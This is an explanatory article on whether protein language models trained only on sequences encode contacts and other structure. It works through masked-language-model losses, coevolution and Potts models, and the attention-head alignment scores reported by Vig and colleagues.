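# Does structure emerge in protein language models trained on sequences alone? What attention probes and linear probes show

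## What is a protein language model, and what would it mean for structure to emerge in one?

A protein language model is a neural network that predicts amino acids from the rest of a protein's sequence. Its design comes from models of human text, with amino acids in place of words, and it is trained on databases of millions or billions of sequences. Many of these models are trained without any three-dimensional structures, yet since 2019 several groups have recovered structural information from inside them, such as which residues touch in the folded protein and which ones bind other molecules. People often describe this as structure "emerging" from sequences, but the word covers several different claims. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of proteins and of transformers, the type of network that most of these models use.

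### Sequences, folds and contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists call an amino acid in the chain a residue. Each kind has a one-letter code, so a protein of L residues can be written as a string of L letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called its fold, which largely determines what the protein can do. Databases hold many orders of magnitude more sequences than experimentally measured structures, so a way to infer structure from sequences alone would be very useful.

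*Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE* (Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard levels of protein structure. Primary structure is the sequence itself, secondary structure is local shape, and tertiary structure is the arrangement of the whole chain. The common kinds of secondary structure are the alpha helix, a coil, and the beta sheet, made of extended strands lying side by side. A short stretch of sequence gives good clues about whether it will coil. Tertiary structure is harder to predict because folding can bring together residues that are far apart in the sequence, such as residues 10 and 90.

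Such a pair is called a contact. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) counts two residues as in contact when they lie within 8 angstroms of each other (an angstrom is a tenth of a nanometre) and at least 6 positions apart in the sequence. The separation rule excludes near neighbours, which are close in any fold because the chain joins them. For a protein of L residues, a contact map is an L-by-L table with a 1 for every pair in contact and a 0 for every other pair. Most entries are 0; in the paper's data, 1.3 percent of all pairs were contacts. Even so, modelling software can build a full three-dimensional structure from an accurate map.

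A binding site is the set of residues through which a protein binds another molecule. Drug developers target the binding site of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme HIV needs to replicate, to shut the enzyme down. In Vig and colleagues' binding-site data, about 4.8 percent of residues are in a binding site. Binding needs a different test from contact because it is a property of a single residue rather than a pair.

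### Training by filling in blanks

Most of the models discussed here train on masked language modelling, in which they predict hidden amino acids in a sequence. For example, the first ten residues of green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that biologists use as a glowing marker, are MSKGEELFTG. Hiding two of them gives MSK_EEL_TG, and the model has to return a probability for each amino acid at each gap. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that define its computation, to raise the probabilities of the correct amino acids, here G and F. Elnaggar and colleagues trained one such model, ProtBert, with 15 percent of residues hidden at a time.

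If M is the set of hidden positions and $x_i$ the true residue at position i, the quantity that training reduces is

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \text{the visible residues})\right]$$

A model that gives each of the 20 amino acids equal probability has a loss of ln 20, about 3.0, per hidden residue. A model that always gives the correct amino acid a probability of 0.25 has a loss of about 1.4. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely options left. It is 20 for the first model and 4 for the second.

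This loss has no term for coordinates, contacts or binding sites. If the parameters end up encoding structural information, it is because that information helps the model predict masked amino acids, or because the model learns it along with something else that helps.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer turns each residue into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the residue's position, because attention by itself ignores order. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. A residue's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state. At the start, the vector encodes little more than the amino acid and its position. In later layers it also depends on the rest of the chain, and the model uses the final hidden states to make its predictions.

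Attention is the step that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

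Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vector. The exponential and the division together are the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and has them add up to 1 for each i. In a chain of three residues where the scaled matches from position 1 are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at position i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. For the whole chain at once, the output is softmax$(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})V$, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions.

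Each layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs, and passes the result through a small network that processes each position separately. For a protein of L residues, the weights of one head form an L-by-L table, called an attention map, which has the same shape as a contact map. Rao, Meier and colleagues argue in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners* (2020) that attention therefore has, in principle, an ideal form for representing contacts between residues.

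An attention map can have the same shape as a contact map without encoding contacts. Contact is symmetric, while $\alpha_{ij}$ and $\alpha_{ji}$ can differ widely, and every row of an attention map must sum to 1, even for a residue with no contacts. A large $\alpha_{ij}$ shows only that j's value vector was weighted heavily in the head's output at i. It doesn't show what that vector contained or whether later layers used it.

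### The models

Much of the work on this question uses the following models.

| Model | First release | Parameters | Layers and heads per layer | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 2019 | 94 million | 12 layers, 12 heads | Pfam, 31 million sequences |
| ProtBert-BFD | 2020 | 420 million | 30 layers, 16 heads | BFD, 2.1 billion sequences |
| ESM-1b | 2020 | 650 million | 33 layers, 20 heads | UniRef50 |
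| ESM-2 | 2022 | 8 million to 15 billion | 33 layers in the 650-million version | about 65 million UniRef sequences |
| ESM Cambrian (ESMC) | 2024 | 300 million, 600 million, 6 billion | 80 layers, 40 heads in the largest | UniRef, MGnify and JGI, about 2.8 billion sequences |

Pfam is a database of protein domains, the units that evolution tends to conserve as a block. UniRef50 clusters known sequences at 50 percent identity, which reduces the number of near-duplicates. BFD adds metagenomic sequences, which come from DNA collected from whole communities of microbes. TapeBert is named after the TAPE benchmark from Rao and Bhattacharya's group. The transformer in the original TAPE paper was smaller, with 38 million parameters and 8 heads per layer, so its scores may not apply to TapeBert.

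Lin, Akin and colleagues introduced ESM-2 in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic level protein structure with a language model* and called its 15-billion-parameter version the largest protein language model to date. The figure of 65 million training sequences comes from *GeoEPred*, a 2026 paper on bacterial proteins that builds on ESM-2. The company EvolutionaryScale then trained ESM Cambrian (ESMC) to replace ESM-2. According to its *ESM Cambrian*, the 300-million-parameter version performs about as well as the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. In May 2026, the non-profit research organisation Biohub (2026) made ESMC freely available together with new structure-prediction software. Size, data and architecture all change from one row of the table to the next, so if a later model scores higher, we can't tell which of them helped.

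### Which systems can show emergence at all

Finding structural information in a model is surprising only if the model wasn't given any, and several well-known systems with similar names were. ESMFold, which predicts the coordinates of a protein's atoms, passes ESM-2's output through a folding module and then a structure module, both trained on known structures. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, a benchmark of structure predictors, reports that ESMFold's training set also included around 13 million structures predicted by AlphaFold. The newer ESMFold2 also adds structure prediction to a separate language model. *ESMC 6B hf*, Biohub's model card for the largest ESMC, describes ESMFold2 as trained on top of a frozen ESMC, meaning that ESMC's own parameters stayed fixed. ESM-3 is a generative model with separate tracks for sequence, structure and function, so finding structure inside it would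 not be surprising.

ESMFold's accuracy is therefore indirect evidence about ESM-2. The folding module's only inputs are the sequence and ESM-2's hidden states, so it must get something useful from the hidden states, but it also uses what it learned from millions of structures. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. They treat ESM-2 as unsupervised, and both the folding module and the "contact head", a small classifier that predicts contacts from attention, as supervised additions.

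### Three claims behind one word

A probe is a simple classifier that takes numbers from inside a trained model and predicts some property. Researchers keep the model fixed and fit only the probe. For example, a linear probe on a hidden state $h$ computes the probability of a binding site as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and fitting adjusts only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. An attention probe has the same form but predicts a property of a pair of residues from attention weights. Fitting either probe requires labelled examples, so the experiment does use structural labels, but only after the language model has been trained.

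If a probe of this kind predicts contacts well, the most modest conclusion is that structure can be decoded from the model. But a sequence largely determines its fold, so a powerful enough predictor could work out the structure from the raw sequence. Successful decoding is therefore evidence about the language model only if the probe is too simple to do that work itself. Researchers check this with control tasks, where the labels are arbitrary, and with uninformative baselines.

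A further claim is that particular components of the model encode structure, for example that one attention head puts most of its large weights on contacts. Decoding structure with a probe does not establish this, because the probe can combine faint signals from hundreds of heads, none of which tracks contacts by itself. Finding structure in a particular head helps explain how the model works. It is also stronger evidence that the model learned the structure, rather than the probe, because a researcher can inspect a single head with hardly any fitting.

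A further claim is that the model uses structure to predict residues. A hidden state can contain information that no later step uses, and an attention head can align with contacts without its output affecting the predictions. Testing this claim requires changing the attention weights or hidden states and measuring whether the predicted amino acids change. Vig and colleagues did not attempt this, and they call their analyses "purely associative". They add that hidden states represent a model's knowledge, "but not necessarily how it operationalizes that knowledge".

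Public statements usually blur these distinctions. Biohub announced ESMC as part of a "world model of protein biology" that has internalised the rules of protein function. Its main laboratory evidence is that 36 to 88 percent of the small binding proteins it designed, depending on the target, did bind. This is impressive for the whole system, but ESMFold2, which was trained to predict structure, designed the proteins, so the result does not isolate what ESMC learned from sequences or show where ESMC stores it.

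### Scoring a contact prediction

Contact predictors score every pair of residues, and researchers check the highest-scoring pairs against the real structure. P@L/2 is the precision of the top L/2 pairs, where L is the number of residues in the protein. In a protein of 100 residues, 2,926 pairs are at least 24 positions apart, the usual threshold for a long-range contact. If 40 of the 50 highest-scoring pairs are true contacts, the precision is 40/50, or 0.80. If 1.3 percent of the pairs were contacts, 50 random picks would include fewer than one on average.

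Precision ignores the contacts that the method missed. Its maximum also varies between proteins, since a 100-residue protein with only 30 long-range contacts cannot score above 0.60 at L/2 even with a perfect ranking. P@L and P@L/5 work the same way with the top 100 or top 20 pairs. The score depends heavily on the cutoff. For long-range contacts from ESM-1b on the same set of proteins, Rao, Meier and their co-authors report a precision of 41.1 percent at L, 53.3 percent at L/2 and 66.1 percent at L/5.

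Papers also define contacts differently. Some use the distance between C-alpha atoms, the backbone carbons to which side chains attach, and others use the distance between C-beta atoms, the first carbon of each side chain. The table includes *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026), which compares ways of reading contacts from several of these models.

| Work | Distance cutoff and atom | Minimum separation | Pairs scored |
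|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues (TAPE) | 8 angstroms | 12 | L/5 |
| Vig and colleagues (probes) | 8 angstroms | 6 | L/5 |
| Rao and colleagues (ESM-1b) | 8 angstroms, C-beta | 6, 12 or 24, reported separately | L, L/2, L/5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 angstroms, C-alpha | more than 24 | L/2 |
| EvolutionaryScale (ESMC) | follows the ESM-1b method | 6 | L |
| Thorstenson | 8 angstroms, C-beta or C-alpha by dataset | 24 | L/2 |

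If distances are measured between the same atoms, a cutoff of 10 angstroms counts every pair that a cutoff of 8 does and some more, so the same predictions will score at least as high. A minimum separation of 6 leaves more true contacts to find than a minimum of 24. Scores from different rows are therefore not directly comparable, but scores for two methods are comparable if one paper runs both on the same proteins under the same definition.

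Two of these papers report different results for the same method, which changes each residue in turn and records how ESM-2's predictions shift elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues report an average precision of 0.80, and Thorstenson gets 0.733 on 200 proteins from the same benchmark. Thorstenson uses a stricter cutoff, a different atom and a smaller version of ESM-2, so the gap has no single cause. Thorstenson also writes that the earlier paper scored the top L pairs, but that paper's methods section gives L/2.

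## Why would predicting hidden amino acids teach a model about contacts?

Residues that touch tend to change together over evolution, which biologists call coevolution. Each one therefore carries information about the other, so learning which residues touch helps a model predict hidden amino acids. Before protein language models existed, researchers predicted contacts from coevolution using a statistical model whose training loss is very close to the loss for predicting hidden amino acids.

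### Coevolution in two columns

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor form a family. Their sequences drift apart, but they usually keep nearly the same fold. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) is a table with one protein per row and matching positions in the same column. Suppose that residues 10 and 90 touch in every member of a family, and that the contact depends on the attraction between lysine (K), which has a positive charge, and glutamate (E), which has a negative one. A mutation that puts two positive charges face to face weakens the fold, and a second mutation can repair it. *Mutual information and variants for protein domain-domain contact prediction* puts this more generally: a change in the size, shape or chemistry of one residue probably needs a compensating change in its neighbour. After many generations, the two columns might look like this:

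| Protein | Column 10 | Column 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A | K | E |
| B | E | K |
| C | K | E |
| D | E | K |

Each column is half K and half E. If the columns varied independently, each of the four possible pairs would appear in a quarter of the proteins. Instead, K–E and E–K each appear in half of them. Mutual information measures this departure from independence:

$$MI_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_{ij}(a,b)\,\ln\frac{f_{ij}(a,b)}{f_i(a)\,f_j(b)}$$

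Here $f_i(a)$ is the share of proteins with amino acid a in column i, and $f_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share with a in column i and b in column j. The toy alignment has two non-zero terms, each equal to ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼), and they add up to ln 2, or about 0.69.

If residue 90 is hidden, a model that doesn't use residue 10 can do no better than give K and E a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of 0.69. With residue 10, it can predict residue 90 with certainty, which reduces the loss to 0. This reduction equals the mutual information between the two positions. For any two columns, mutual information is the most that one can reduce the average loss for predicting the other.

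Real contacts are less consistent. Among ten proteins, for example, four might have K–E, four E–K, one K–K and one E–E. The charges would then be opposite in 80 percent of them, the mutual information would be 0.19, and knowing residue 10 would lower the best possible loss from 0.69 to 0.50. The reduction is smaller, but training still favours a model that learns the pattern. Vig and colleagues suggest that one reason for attention heads to focus on contacts is that the residues touching a masked position may be valuable context for predicting it.

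Some contacts produce no correlation between columns. If every protein in the family has K in column 10 and E in column 90, the mutual information between the two columns is zero, and a model can predict each residue without using the other. *Improved contact prediction in proteins* (Ekeberg, Lövkvist and colleagues, 2012) points out that methods based on correlation can't predict contacts between fully conserved residues.

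### Correlation without contact

Columns can also be correlated when their residues don't touch. Suppose residue A touches B and B touches C, and that each touching pair has opposite charges in 95 percent of proteins. A and C then have the same charge in 90.5 percent of them (0.95² + 0.05²), which gives a mutual information of 0.38. That is twice the 0.19 of the real contact above, so ranking pairs by mutual information would put the false contact above the real one. The correlation between A and C is indirect, meaning that A doesn't help predict C once B is known.

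Shared ancestry is another source of correlation. Vorberg, Seemayer and Söding (2018), in *Synthetic protein alignments by CCMgen quantify noise in residue-residue contact prediction*, give the example of two ancestral sequences, DSMF and ETMF. Most descendants of the first inherit DS at the first two positions, and most descendants of the second inherit ET. The first two alignment columns therefore look coupled, even though the mutations that separated the two branches were independent. Correlations can also come from constraints on residues that bind other proteins or the molecules an enzyme acts on, as *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models* notes.

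Learning a correlation between amino acids lowers a language model's masked loss by the same amount whatever caused the correlation. Training therefore favors learning a family's ancestry as much as its contacts.

### The Potts model

To separate direct from indirect correlation, researchers fit all pairs of columns at once. The usual tool is the Potts model, which comes from statistical physics. It gives each sequence $x$ in an alignment of L columns an energy, and sequences with lower energy are more probable:

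$$E(x) = -\sum_i h_i(x_i) - \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(x_i, x_j), \qquad P(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

The term $h_i(a)$ is high if amino acid a is common in column i. The coupling $J_{ij}(a,b)$ is high if a in column i occurs with b in column j more often than the rest of the model explains. In the chain of three residues, the A–B and B–C couplings already account for the correlation between A and C, so the A–C coupling can be zero. According to Ekeberg and colleagues, contact prediction became much more accurate when researchers switched from raw correlations to direct interactions.

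Fitting the model exactly is impractical because Z is a sum over every possible sequence. With 20 amino acids plus a symbol for gaps, an alignment of 100 columns has 21¹⁰⁰ of them. Pseudolikelihood avoids the sum by predicting one residue at a time from all the others:

$$p(x_i = a \mid \text{the rest}) = \frac{\exp\big(h_i(a) + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}(a, x_j)\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big(h_i(c) + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}(c, x_j)\big)}$$

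The denominator now has only 21 terms. The loss is the negative log of this probability, summed over positions and averaged over the sequences in the alignment.

If K and E are the only amino acids, we can fit the noisy alignment of ten proteins by setting the $h$ terms to zero and the coupling to +0.69 for opposite charges and −0.69 for equal charges. When residue 10 is K, the exponentials for residue 90 are 2 for E and 0.5 for K, so E has a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.80, as in the data.

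A Potts model needs a lot of data. Ekeberg and colleagues put the number of parameters at roughly 500,000 to 20 million for families with 50 to 300 columns, while most families have between 100 and 100,000 known sequences. They therefore penalise large couplings and give less weight to sequences that are at least 90 percent identical to others in the alignment. *Large-scale determination of previously unsolved protein structures using evolutionary information* uses Gremlin, a widely used program that fits Potts models by pseudolikelihood, and reports that accuracy depends on the number of sequences relative to the protein's length. Of the 10,358 chains with known structures it examined, only 3,392 had more than ten sequences per residue.

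### From couplings to a contact map

A fitted Potts model has a whole table of couplings for each pair of columns, and a contact map needs one number. Different sets of $h$ and $J$ can describe the same probabilities, so Ekeberg and colleagues first shift each table until all its rows and columns average zero. They then take the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries:

$$S_{ij} = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} J_{ij}(a,b)^2}$$

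The toy table has four entries of ±0.69, so its score is 1.39. The sign of a coupling doesn't matter, only its size.

Some positions score highly with almost every other position. Vorberg and colleagues trace most of this background to how variable a column is. Estimated couplings are rarely exactly zero, even for columns that have nothing to do with each other, and variable columns have more combinations of amino acids over which these small errors add up. Average product correction (APC) estimates the background from the row totals and subtracts it:

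$$S^{APC}_{ij} = S_{ij} - \frac{S_i\,S_j}{S}$$

$S_i$ and $S_j$ are the sums of rows i and j, and $S$ is the sum of the whole table. In an example with six positions, 1, 2 and 3 are highly variable. Those three score 0.9 with each other and 0.6 with the remaining positions. Positions 4, 5 and 6 score 0.4 with each other, except for 5 and 6, which touch and score 0.8. This gives $S = 19.4$.

| Pair | Raw score | Row sums | Background | After APC |
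|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (no contact) | 0.9 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 1 and 5 (no contact) | 0.6 | 3.6 and 3.0 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 5 and 6 (contact) | 0.8 | 3.0 and 3.0 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The real contact, which had ranked below the variable pairs, moves to the top of the list. Researchers introduced APC partly to remove the effects of shared ancestry, but Vorberg and colleagues conclude that it mainly removes the effect of column variability, which they estimate contributes about twice as much noise as shared ancestry does.

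The full procedure works well on large families. Ekeberg and colleagues tested it on 17 of them, counting a pair of residues as a contact if a non-hydrogen atom in one was within 8.5 angstroms of a non-hydrogen atom in the other. For one family of 70-residue domains, the 80 highest-scoring pairs were all contacts, as were 156 of the top 200. A high score is good evidence of a contact, but most contacts in the 17 families did not have high scores, so a low score is only weak evidence against one.

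### From one family to all proteins

In their 2020 paper, Rao and colleagues set the two losses side by side. Recall that the masked loss adds up −log p over a random set M of hidden residues, each predicted from the visible ones. The pseudolikelihood loss hides one residue at a time and adds up over all L positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudolikelihood}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p(x_i \mid x_j,\ j \neq i)$$

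If M always contained exactly one position, the two losses would differ only by a constant factor, which is why Rao and colleagues describe masked language modelling as a generalisation of the Potts objective. The two approaches differ more in their data and in what their parameters represent.

| | Potts model | Protein language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | one aligned family | millions of unaligned sequences from many families |
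| Hidden at a time | one residue | several residues |
| Interaction between two positions | a fixed table for that pair of columns | attention weights, computed anew for each sequence |
| Steps for a new protein | find relatives, align them, fit a model | run the trained model once |

The Potts model is fitted to an alignment, where each column holds matching residues from every protein, so a single table can describe how columns 10 and 90 interact. In raw sequences, the residue from column 90 might be at position 84 in one protein and 131 in another, so a language model has to recognise from the surrounding sequence which residues correspond. Rao and colleagues tested this by inserting runs of the amino acid alanine into 1,000 sequences. They could add up to 256 residues at either end, or 64 in the middle, before ESM-1b's contact predictions got significantly worse. They take this as a sign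 that ESM-1b has learned an implicit alignment.

### Factored attention

The similarity between the losses doesn't explain how a transformer could store couplings. In *Interpreting Potts and Transformer Protein Models Through the Lens of Simplified Attention*, Bhattacharya, Thomas and colleagues (2021) introduced factored attention, a model halfway between a Potts model and a transformer.

It starts from the observation that many contacts in a protein rely on the same chemistry. A Potts model has to learn the attraction between K and E separately for every pair of columns where it occurs. Factored attention instead keeps a small pool of 20-by-20 tables $W_V^h$, one per head, and lets every pair of columns draw on them. An L-by-L map for each head sets how strongly each pair uses that head's table:

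$$J_{ij}(a,b) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{symm}\Big(\text{softmax}\big(W_Q^h {W_K^h}^T\big)\Big)_{ij}\; W_V^h(a,b)$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ each have L rows and d columns, where d is the head size. The softmax works along each row, and symm averages the map with its transpose so that i and j are interchangeable. The model uses the queries, keys and values of a transformer, simplified so that the attention weights depend only on the positions, not on which amino acids are there. Making the weights also depend on the sequence turns the model into standard attention.

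With enough heads, factored attention is a Potts model. If every pair of columns has its own head, that head's attention map can put weight only on that pair and on the diagonal, which the energy ignores. Each pair then has its own table, as in a Potts model. With fewer heads, pairs have to share tables.

Sharing saves parameters. For a protein of length L, a Potts model needs L(L−1)/2 tables of 400 numbers, while factored attention with H heads of size d needs H(2Ld + 400) numbers. At 300 residues, the Potts model has 17.9 million parameters, and factored attention with 256 heads of size 32 has 5.0 million. The Potts count grows with the square of the length, while the factored attention count grows linearly. The number of contacts also grows roughly in proportion to length, and each residue has few of them. In the 15,051 structures that Bhattacharya and colleagues examined, 80 percent of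 residues had four contacts or fewer, which suits a softmax that concentrates weight on a few positions.

They then compared the models on 748 families, counting pairs at least 6 positions apart:

| Model | Fitted to | Median P@L | Parameters for all 748 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts model | each alignment separately | 0.47 | 12 billion |
| Factored attention, 256 heads | each alignment separately | 0.46 | 3.2 billion |
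| ProtBert-BFD | unaligned sequences from BFD | 0.48 | 420 million |

The comparison slightly favours ProtBert-BFD because its score comes from averaging six of its 480 heads, which the researchers picked by checking every head against known structures. The other two models used no structures. APC raises the median for the two smaller models, by 0.10 for the Potts model and 0.07 for factored attention, but makes a negligible difference for ProtBert-BFD.

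In another experiment, the researchers trained factored attention on a single family, froze its tables of amino-acid preferences, and relearned only the position maps for the other 747. Precision fell by more than 0.05 in only six families, and the largest drop was 0.11. The chemistry of contacts seems to carry over from one family to another, so one network could learn it once and use it for every family. The researchers also trained the Potts model and factored attention with the masked loss instead of pseudolikelihood, and contact precision was only slightly lower. These models can therefore learn contacts by predicting several hidden residues at once, at least when the sequences are aligned.

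The sharing has limits. Matching the Potts model on the top L contacts across all families took 256 heads, although 128 were enough for the top L/5. On one favourable family, four heads reached a P@L/5 of 0.78, against 0.86 for the Potts model. They used about 300 times fewer parameters but needed nearly 10,000 training steps instead of about 100.

### What depth adds

A single layer of ordinary attention did worse than factored attention at every alignment size in this benchmark. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) help explain why in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*. They generated 3,000 artificial sequences of length 20 from a Potts model with known interactions. In this model, all pairs of positions share one table of amino-acid preferences and differ only in interaction strength, so one attention head is enough. They proved that a single layer of factored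 attention has exactly the form of this model's conditional probabilities, and that its masked loss, with one residue hidden at a time, is the pseudolikelihood loss. With enough data, the estimates converge on the true couplings.

In Rende and colleagues' experiment, factored attention reached the lowest possible loss and recovered the interaction map, while one layer of ordinary attention recovered the map only partly. In ordinary attention, each vector combines position and amino acid, so the attention weights mix the two kinds of information. The loss fell as the researchers reduced this mixing. A transformer with three ordinary layers also did better than one with a single layer, but researchers could no longer read its couplings from a single map.

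Depth matters more with real proteins. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that single-layer attention did significantly worse when trained on unaligned families, which suggests that later layers are needed to work out which residues correspond. Training on many families also helps when a protein has few known relatives. ProtBert-BFD was more precise than the Potts model on alignments with fewer than 256 sequences, and the two were about equal above 1,024.

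So attention can represent couplings, and the masked loss can train it to do so. This doesn't show that large models work this way, and *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, 2026) reports evidence that these models don't compute contacts from column statistics alone.

### Do better predictions come with better contacts?

If learning contacts helps a model fill in masked residues, the two abilities should improve together. Rao and colleagues checked this by saving copies of ESM-1b and three sizes of its predecessor, ESM-1 (6, 12 and 34 layers), during training. For each copy, they measured perplexity on held-out UniRef50 sequences and the long-range P@L of contacts read from attention by a small classifier.

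Within each model, contact precision rose linearly as perplexity fell. The 12-layer and 34-layer versions of ESM-1 also had the same precision at the same perplexity. This match is more informative than the linear trend, because almost anything a network learns improves during training and so correlates with perplexity. If depth itself produced the contacts, the deeper model should have had higher precision at equal perplexity. It did have higher precision by the end of training, 34.7 percent against 23.7, but it had also become better at predicting amino acids than the 12-layer model.

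The result still doesn't show that learning contacts lowers perplexity. Getting better at recognising protein families could improve a model's contacts and its predictions separately. Perplexity also averages over all residues, including conserved ones that a model can predict without knowing what they touch. And the relation holds only among models trained in the same way. ESM-1b had a different masking pattern, so Rao and colleagues don't compare its perplexity with ESM-1's. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal? (2024)* warns that such comparisons are often not straightforward. It reports a perplexity of 11.43 for a model with 35 million parameters and 10.98 for the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2, a small gap for a 400-fold difference in size.

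Later work extends the pattern but doesn't settle its cause. EvolutionaryScale found that contact precision rose steadily with training compute over several orders of magnitude, and that the results of larger training runs could be predicted from smaller ones. It tested only on structures newer than a May 2023 cutoff. *Language models of protein sequences at the scale of evolution* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2022), the preprint that introduced ESMFold, reports that ESMFold is about as accurate as AlphaFold2 on sequences where the language model's perplexity is low.

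A stronger test is to change the perplexity and see whether the predicted structure changes too. *One protein is all you need (2024)* trains a model further on the single sequence whose structure it will predict, and finds that lowering the perplexity this way can improve the prediction. A single sequence contains no coevolution, so the extra training can't supply new correlations between columns. The improvement must come from better use of what the model had already learned, but the training changes too much inside the model at once to show whether that was knowledge of contacts.

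## Do single attention heads line up with contacts?

Vig and colleagues examined five protein language models head by head. In each model, they found a head whose large attention weights join touching residues about 45 to 63 percent of the time, although only 1.3 percent of all residue pairs touch. None of the models had been given a structure. The researchers also fitted nothing to the attention weights, so no probe could have learned the contacts itself. It is still uncertain why these heads line up with contacts. They could do so partly because they favour certain distances along the chain or certain amino acids.

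### The alignment score

The score is the share of a head's large attention weights that join two residues in contact:

$$p_\alpha(f) = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} f(i,j)\;\mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(x) > \theta]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij}(x) > \theta]}$$

The sums run over every protein x in the dataset and every pair of positions in it. $f(i,j)$ is 1 if residues i and j are in contact and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the weight is above the threshold θ, which Vig and colleagues set to 0.3.

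Take a chain of ten residues that folds back on itself like a hairpin, so that 1 touches 10, 2 touches 9 and 3 touches 8. Contacts must be at least 6 positions apart, so only the pairs 1–10 and 2–9 count. Suppose that one head's map contains these weights, and that its other weights are small and fall on pairs that aren't contacts:

| From → to | Weight | Positions apart | Above 0.3? | Contact? |
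|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 10 | 0.60 | 9 | yes | yes |
| 2 → 9 | 0.50 | 7 | yes | yes |
| 9 → 2 | 0.80 | 7 | yes | yes |
| 2 → 1 | 0.35 | 1 | yes | no, too near along the chain |
| 3 → 8 | 0.70 | 5 | yes | no, too near along the chain |
| 7 → 1 | 0.40 | 6 | yes | no, the residues don't touch |
| 10 → 1 | 0.25 | 9 | no | yes |

Six attention weights pass the threshold and three of them join contacts, so the head scores 50 percent. The background rate is 4 percent, because 4 of the 100 entries in the map are contacts (two pairs, each in both directions). The weight from position 10 to position 1 also joins a contact, but it is below the threshold.

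Vig and colleagues also give a version of the score that adds up the weights instead of counting them. In the example, the weights on contacts sum to 2.15. Each of the 10 rows sums to 1, so the whole map sums to 10 and the head would score 21.5 percent.

The proteins were 5,000 randomly chosen chains with known structures from the TAPE benchmark. They contain 1,067,712 residues, or about 214 per chain. To save memory, the researchers cut chains off at 512 residues, which affected about 6 percent of them.

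The researchers excluded attention to the markers that the models add at the start and end of every sequence. Earlier work on text models had found that heads often attend to the end marker when no other position is useful to attend to. They also dropped any head with fewer than 100 attention weights above the threshold across all 5,000 proteins.

### The best head in each model

Besides TapeBert and ProtBert-BFD, the study covers three models from Elnaggar's group. ProtBert has the same design as ProtBert-BFD but was trained on about a tenth as many sequences. ProtAlbert uses one set of parameters for all its layers. ProtXLNet predicts residues one after another in varying orders instead of filling in masked positions.

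| Model | Heads in total | Training sequences | Best head's score | Multiple of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TapeBert | 144 | 31 million | 44.7% | 34 |
| ProtAlbert | 768 | 216 million | 55.7% | 43 |
| ProtBert | 480 | 216 million | 58.5% | 45 |
| ProtBert-BFD | 480 | 2.1 billion | 63.2% | 49 |
| ProtXLNet | 480 | 216 million | 44.5% | 34 |

The same pattern appears in five models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The cleanest comparison in the table is between ProtBert and ProtBert-BFD, which was trained on ten times as many sequences but scores less than five points higher.

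The most aligned heads are in the deepest layers. This makes sense if recognising a contact requires context, which hidden states gain only as they pass through the layers. A head that receives only amino acids and positions can't match a lysine at position 10 with the right one of a dozen glutamates. In ProtAlbert, a head in the last layer applies the same matrices as its counterpart in the first, so any difference between the two must come from the hidden states they receive.

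Thorstenson found a similar concentration in the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. Taking heads only from layers 28 to 32 lowered precision by about one point compared with choosing from all layers, although two useful heads were in layers 26 and 27.

### Head 12-4

The TapeBert head that lines up best with contacts is 12-4, the fourth head of the twelfth and last layer. In the first version of their paper, Vig and colleagues used the weighted score and dropped attention weights below 0.1. Head 12-4 then had 28 percent of its attention on contacts, and no other head had more than 7 percent.

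Head 12-4's score depends a good deal on the cutoff. It is 28 percent on that weighted measure, 44.7 percent when counting only weights above 0.3, and 76 percent for weights above 0.9. Larger weights are more likely to mark contacts, as one would expect if the head were tracking them.

Vig and colleagues called the head's weights a well-calibrated estimate of the probability of contact. They grouped pairs by attention weight and found a correlation of 0.97 between the weight and the share of pairs in contact. This is limited evidence of calibration, because a high correlation shows only that the points lie near some line, while calibration requires the contact probability to equal the weight. If every contact probability were half the attention weight, the correlation would still be perfect. High weights in fact overestimate the probability, since only 76 percent of pairs with weights above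 0.9 are in contact and calibration would require more than 90 percent.

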